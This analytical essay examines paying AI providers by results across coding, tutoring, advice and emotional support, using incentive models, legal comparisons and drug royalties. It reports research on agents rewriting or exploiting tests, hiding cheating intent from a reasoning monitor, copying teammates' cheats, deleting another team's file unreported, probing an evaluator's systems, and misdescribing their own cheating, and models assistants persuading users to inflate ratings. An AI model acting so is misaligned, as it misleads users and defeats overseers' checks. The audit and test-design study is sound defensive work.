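The contracts in customer service, health care, job programmes and village schools each covered one kind of work, so the parties could define success for it. But a general-purpose assistant may fix a program, explain fractions and comfort someone after a break-up in one afternoon, for the same $20 a month.

Estrada reported in *4 questions that reveal if your AI spend is paying off* (2026) that OpenAI's Sarah Friar has urged businesses to judge AI by the cost of each successful task, counting only work that meets a defined quality standard. A company can set that standard for invoices or bug fixes, but success is much harder to define when someone asks an assistant whether to leave their job.

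### Four uses of one assistant

| Use | Result the user wants | When it appears | Who can observe it | What else could cause it | How the assistant could influence the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing code | The program works and nothing else breaks | Minutes for most faults, months for some | The user, through tests and later use | A colleague's change | Exploiting or rewriting the tests |
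| Tutoring | The pupil can solve new problems alone | Weeks to years | Teachers and examiners | School, parents, growing older | Giving away answers, or teaching only what the test covers |
| Advice on a decision | A better choice than the user would have made alone | Months or years, sometimes never | The user, who sees only the option taken | Luck and other people's actions | Persuading the user that the choice was right |
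| Emotional support | The user copes better | An hour for relief, months for recovery | Mostly the user, partly friends | Time, friends, treatment | Comforting the user just before asking for a rating |

Fixing code suits a results fee best. A company can run tests within minutes and hide some of them from the agent. It is also fairly clear what would have happened without the agent, because bugs rarely fix themselves. But an agent can pass a test without doing the job. The US standards agency NIST found agents that solved benchmark tasks with information they weren't meant to have. A paying customer may not mind where a working fix came from, but will object if the agent has rewritten the test.

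A tutoring fee based on homework marks rewards an assistant for giving away the answers. An exam set by someone else is a better measure, but most children get better at mathematics over a year anyway, so a higher score doesn't show that the tutor helped. A school system could measure the tutor's effect by giving the tutor to a random half of its pupils and comparing the two groups. With 400 pupils in each group, it would detect a modest gain of 0.2 standard deviations about four times in five. Paying for tutoring by results could therefore make sense for schools, but not for parents, who have too few children to make this comparison.

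Nobody can see what would have happened if a person had decided differently. If someone leaves a secure job for a start-up that fails within a year, the advice to leave may still have been sensible. A provider that advised 100,000 people could try to show that they did better on average than similar people it hadn't advised, but it would first have to agree with its customers on what "better" means, since one person may want more money and another more time with their children.

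Emotional support has the least reliable record of the four. Someone who talks to an assistant every night and always gives it the highest rating might be recovering or withdrawing from their friends. As with the patients in Medicare's ACCESS experiment, many users would also feel better after a month whatever the assistant did.

### When the user's rating sets the fee

Users could judge the results themselves. They know their own aims better than a provider does, and the same five-point scale works for all four uses. But the assistant would be talking to the person who decides whether its provider gets the fee, so the provider could gain by having it influence the rating.

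Suppose the user with the start-up offer pays $5 if they rate the advice as helpful. A candid answer that dwells on the risks leads to a good decision 70% of the time and is rated helpful 60% of the time. For a reassuring answer, the figures are 55% and 80%. The provider earns an average of $3 from the candid answer and $4 from the reassuring one. If a good decision is worth $2,000 more to the user than a bad one, the reassuring answer earns the provider $1 more on average but costs the user an average of $300.

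In the earlier example of the sleep tracker, gaming wasted effort but didn't harm the user. Persuasion can. Let e be the provider's effort on real help and m its effort on persuasion, and suppose a unit of persuasion does as much harm as a unit of help does good:

value = e − m
rating = e + m
cost = (e² + m²) / 2.

If the user pays b for each unit of the rating, the provider sets both e and m to b. The value to the user is then zero at every rate, but the user pays 2b², so the best rate is zero.

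This is a deliberately bad case, and persuasion will often do less harm. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that thumbs-up ratings can encourage flattery even when no fee depends on them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot lower. Obvious flattery may therefore earn less than advice that seems balanced but steers the user towards feeling satisfied. That steering would be harder for an auditor to spot.

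Asking for the rating six months later would help with code, because by then the user knows whether the program kept working. It would help less with the job, since people often defend decisions they can't reverse. The user may also have spent those six months discussing the new job with the same assistant.

### Waiting for the real result

A provider could instead charge according to how the user's life went. That removes much of the reward for a pleasant conversation, but the result may come too late to guide the provider. For example, a fee based on users' lives two years after GPT-5's launch would not be due until August 2027, and OpenAI's paying users had already moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6 by October 2026. The fee would give OpenAI a reason to care about long-term effects when it designed a model, but OpenAI wouldn't learn which design choices had worked until it had replaced the model.

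The measurement would also be intrusive. To judge whether emotional support had worked, someone would need to follow the user's sleep, medical appointments, work and contact with friends. Many people confide in an assistant because they don't want others to know. Users who refused to share their data would be left out of the calculation, and they might well differ from those who agreed. A provider that held the data could also use it to make its assistant more persuasive.

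### What changes when the worker is an AI

Human contractors also game their measures, as the American training centres did, but a contractor who finds a loophole usually exploits it only in their own cases. If an AI provider trains its model on which tasks earned a fee, every copy of the model may learn the same trick, possibly without the provider knowing. The habit can also spread beyond the original task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

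Punishing the cheating that a monitor catches can make cheating harder to detect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which agents were trained partly on a monitor's verdict on their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

Attempts are also cheap. Suppose an agent can't fix a bug, but the customer's test wrongly passes 5% of bad fixes. One attempt has a 5% chance of earning the fee. If the test's mistakes are independent, twenty different attempts have a 64% chance, and at 10 cents each they cost at most $2. A human programmer would rarely write twenty complete fixes in the hope that one would pass. Customers can protect themselves by limiting the number of attempts or by running a hidden test once on the final version.

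Another AI could check the assistant's work, as Zendesk does for its support agents, but it may share the assistant's errors, particularly if both use the same model. Suppose the assistant gives 100 wrong answers. A judge that independently misses a tenth of them would approve 10. If the judge shares the assistant's misunderstanding in half of the cases and misses a tenth of the rest, it would approve 55.

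AI judges can still be very good when the fault is visible. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read 172 pieces of code that cheated on a test and approved only one. A conversation doesn't show in the same way whether the user made the right career choice.

### How often agents cheat

Several tests published in the second half of 2026 measure how often agents cheat when they have a task to complete. None of them involves payment, so they don't show whether a fee would make agents cheat more often.

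The broadest comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched on 1 December. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. A fee for each megabyte freed would have rewarded the agent's provider for deleting that file.

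OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The estimates are imprecise (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8%), but not enough to explain a gap between 1% and 60%. Gray Swan paid for these tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest.

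*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than others, which suggests that the details of training matter a lot. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. A contract that pays by results therefore can't rely on the agent's own account of how it got the result.

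A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's systems. If a provider earns nothing when its agent reports that a task can't be done, the agent could face similar situations often.

Vaid's study comes closest to showing what an outcome fee might do. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the fault instead. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated when they were on teams with no earlier work to look at. Vaid promised no money, but an agent working under a contract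 that pays for passing tests would get much the same message.

Cheating also spread between agents. 94% of agents cheated once they could see a teammate's accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

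These figures don't predict how often agents cheat at work. Vaid used only programming problems with a faulty test and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Still, a provider would create similar conditions if it let its agents learn from a shared record of work that had earned a fee.

Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier labelled 87 of them as reports of faking a metric and 45 as reports of tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and there is no count of the tasks that went well, so these figures can't show how often agents do either.

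### A share of customers' discoveries

In January 2026, Friar predicted that drug discovery would see outcome-based pricing, as well as licences and agreements based on intellectual property that "share in the value created". At Davos that month, she suggested that OpenAI could take a licence to a drug that a customer discovered with its technology, according to The Information's *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers’ AI-Aided Discoveries*.

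Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of anyone's invention. Kevin Weil of OpenAI replied that such a claim would require a special agreement with a company and wouldn't affect individual users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. In February Sam Altman said OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" in return, but had no such partnerships, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

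A royalty on drug sales avoids some of the problems of a rating, because sales are public or auditable and a chatbot can't get a medicine through a clinical trial by being persuasive. But it is hard to tell how much of a drug's success is due to the AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, argues that trials hold up new medicines far more than discovery does, and that AI-designed drugs do better in early safety trials but are no more likely to win approval. He compares the idea to giving Stephen King free Microsoft Word in exchange for a share of his next book.

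The comparison with Word is too harsh if the AI proposes the molecule itself, since Word doesn't suggest plots. But the royalty would be the same whether the AI supplied the crucial idea or tidied up a report. In 机器之心's *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026), Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, describes a similar ambition for sales software, which is to charge a customer $2 because the software earned them $20 or even $40. Someone has to establish that the customer wouldn't have earned the $20 anyway, and a generous assumption about what would have happened without the software can be expensive, as the Utah preschool bond shows for a different kind of program.

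A royalty can be a sensible way to finance research. Suppose a project needs $2 million of computing and has a 10% chance of producing a drug that sells $1 billion a year for a decade, starting ten years from now. A 2% royalty on those sales is worth about $5 million today, at a discount rate of 10%. A large drug company would rather pay the $2 million, but a start-up without the money might accept the royalty. OpenAI would then be taking a risk that the start-up's other investors might not. Altman makes essentially this argument. He expects scientific discovery with AI to need so much capital that OpenAI might act as an investor.

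Whether customers agree to a royalty also depends on market power. A provider with the only model good enough for the work could demand a royalty well above what the model contributed. For now, drug companies can buy such tools without giving up any rights to a drug. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* reports that Chai Discovery, an OpenAI-backed start-up, signed up six drug companies in nine months by licensing and customising its models, and that it develops no drugs of its own.

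One of those companies, GSK, ran a test that would suit a results contract. It chose the biological targets, made and tested Chai's designs in its own laboratories, and found working designs for every target. If Chai earned a fee for each design that passed such a test, it would be paid years sooner than with a royalty, and there would be far less doubt about who deserved the credit. The fee wouldn't reward Chai for a drug that eventually helped patients, but most of what happens after the laboratory stage is outside Chai's control.

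The Information reported that older AI drug companies such as Recursion agreed to large bounties for successful drugs, but that few if any had paid off by early 2026. The report was quoted in a Hacker News thread, *OpenAI to Take a Percentage from Customer AI-Assisted R&D Outcomes*.

The AI companies have also begun buying drug businesses. In October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, which makes agents that help manage drug development (Mills, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, 2026). A week later Anthropic announced it had bought Mithril Medicine, a company with one employee and treatments in development for two rare muscular dystrophies (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs*, 2026). A provider that owns a drug doesn't have to argue with a customer about its share, but it may start competing with the drug companies that type their confidential research into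 its assistant.

### The lawyer's third

Lawyers have long charged by results. Under a contingency fee, an American lawyer typically takes about a third of what the client recovers, and nothing if the case fails. This works reasonably well because the lawyer and client can both see how much money was recovered, and the defendant would rarely have paid it without a claim.

Even so, the lawyer's and client's interests differ. Suppose the other side offers $90,000, and another 200 hours of work would raise the expected recovery to $120,000. The extra work would gain the client $20,000 but the lawyer only $10,000, or $50 an hour, so the lawyer has a reason to recommend settling.

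Professional rules limit the harm that lawyers' contingency fees can do. The client decides whether to settle, and the lawyer must put the client's interests first. American rules also forbid contingency fees for criminal defense and for securing a divorce. A lawyer paid only if a couple divorced would have a reason to discourage them from reconciling. An assistant paid by results for relationship advice could have a similar conflict, with no professional body to forbid the fee.

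### Combining a flat fee with other protections

A provider could keep the subscription and refund customers when the work fails. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, promises business customers up to $10 million in credits if its work turns out to be worth less than they paid, according to 机器之心. Since the customer has already paid, a refund can act as a fine for failure, which an ordinary results contract lacks. The provider has to charge more to cover the cost of failures, as it would under any payment for successes. Refunds also don't help customers who never notice that an answer was bad, and credits are worth less than cash to a customer who wants to leave.

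A provider could also add a small payment for results to a flat fee. Palantir has long combined fixed, usage and outcome fees in its contracts with large companies. The model of persuasion above suggests why a small payment may be safer than a large one. Suppose renewals give the provider 30% of the value of any real help and cost it 30% of any harm. With a flat fee alone, the provider sets e to 0.3 and m to zero, for a surplus of about 0.26. An extra payment of 0.3 per unit of the rating raises e to 0.6 and still produces no persuasion, because the provider would lose as much in renewals as it gained from higher ratings. The surplus rises to 0.42, out of a possible 0.5. If the extra payment is 0.5 per unit instead, the provider does use persuasion, which cancels almost all of the gain over the flat fee alone.

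That depends on users eventually noticing the harm and leaving. A small payment also does little to stop the provider from neglecting work that earns no bonus. If only bug fixes earn one, the provider has a reason to train mostly for code and less for questions about a break-up.

Customers can use random audits to check work that would cost too much to inspect in full. Saig and colleagues give the example of an organisation that commits to inspecting 10% of the code modules that pass a first check. That promise is hard to keep when few modules are bad. If an audit costs $10 and a bad module brings a $50 refund, auditing pays for itself only when more than a fifth of the modules are bad. A customer who thinks only of the immediate cost will stop auditing below that rate, and a provider that expects this can keep its failure rate just under a fifth. An outside auditor with a fixed contract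 would avoid the problem.

Customers may also do better by choosing which work to audit. Saig and colleagues used results from SWE-Bench, the set of real software bugs, to simulate a customer who runs two tests and then decides whether to run eight more. When tests were cheap, the customer under the best contract ran the extra ones on work that had passed both. As tests became more expensive, the customer ran the extra ones only on work that had failed both, and finally on none. A good model seldom fails both tests, so checking only those failures is a cheap way to discourage a provider from using a bad one.

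Customers could also mix a few tasks containing a deliberate loophole in with real work. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting cheating, and instead builds tasks with a loophole that leaves clear evidence when an agent uses it. Such tasks would show whether an agent takes shortcuts, but not whether it used a loophole nobody had thought of.

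Audits recover money more reliably than they change behaviour. When Vaid added a line to the shared record saying that an audit had overturned an accepted cheat, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell only from 96% to 68%. A provider would probably need to delete the bad example from the record as well as return the fee.

An independent judge deals with the conflict of interest in having a provider count its own successes. The judge should use a different model from the assistant's, or have people check a sample, so that it is less likely to repeat the assistant's errors. But like Zendesk's check, a judge who reads only a conversation about grief can't tell how the person felt a month later. The user also might not want a stranger to read the conversation.

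Delaying part of the payment rewards results that last. A software company could hold back a quarter of the fee for a bug fix until the program has run for 90 days, and a school could do the same until pupils sit a test the following term. But delay makes it harder to tell whether the assistant caused the result. Over a year, the pupil will have had new teachers and the program will have had new code, so the provider will bear more risk from changes it didn't make and will charge more.

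For advice and emotional support, it may be better not to pay for the result. A provider could instead charge a flat fee and accept a duty of loyalty, which is a legal obligation to act in someone's best interests, like the one a lawyer owes a client. It would then break the law if it took a hidden commission on something it recommended, or if it knowingly released a version that kept users coming back by misleading them. Users can't see such decisions, but a court could order the provider to hand over its test results and internal messages. For the GPT-4o update, those records would probably show who authorised the release and on what evidence, questions that Georgetown Law raised.

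A duty of loyalty would do much less to prevent skimping. The insomniac's assistant could be entirely loyal and still give a brief, average answer, because its provider saves ten cents by limiting how long it thinks. A court can recognise a bribe or a deliberate deception, but it would struggle to decide how much computing a loyal answer requires.
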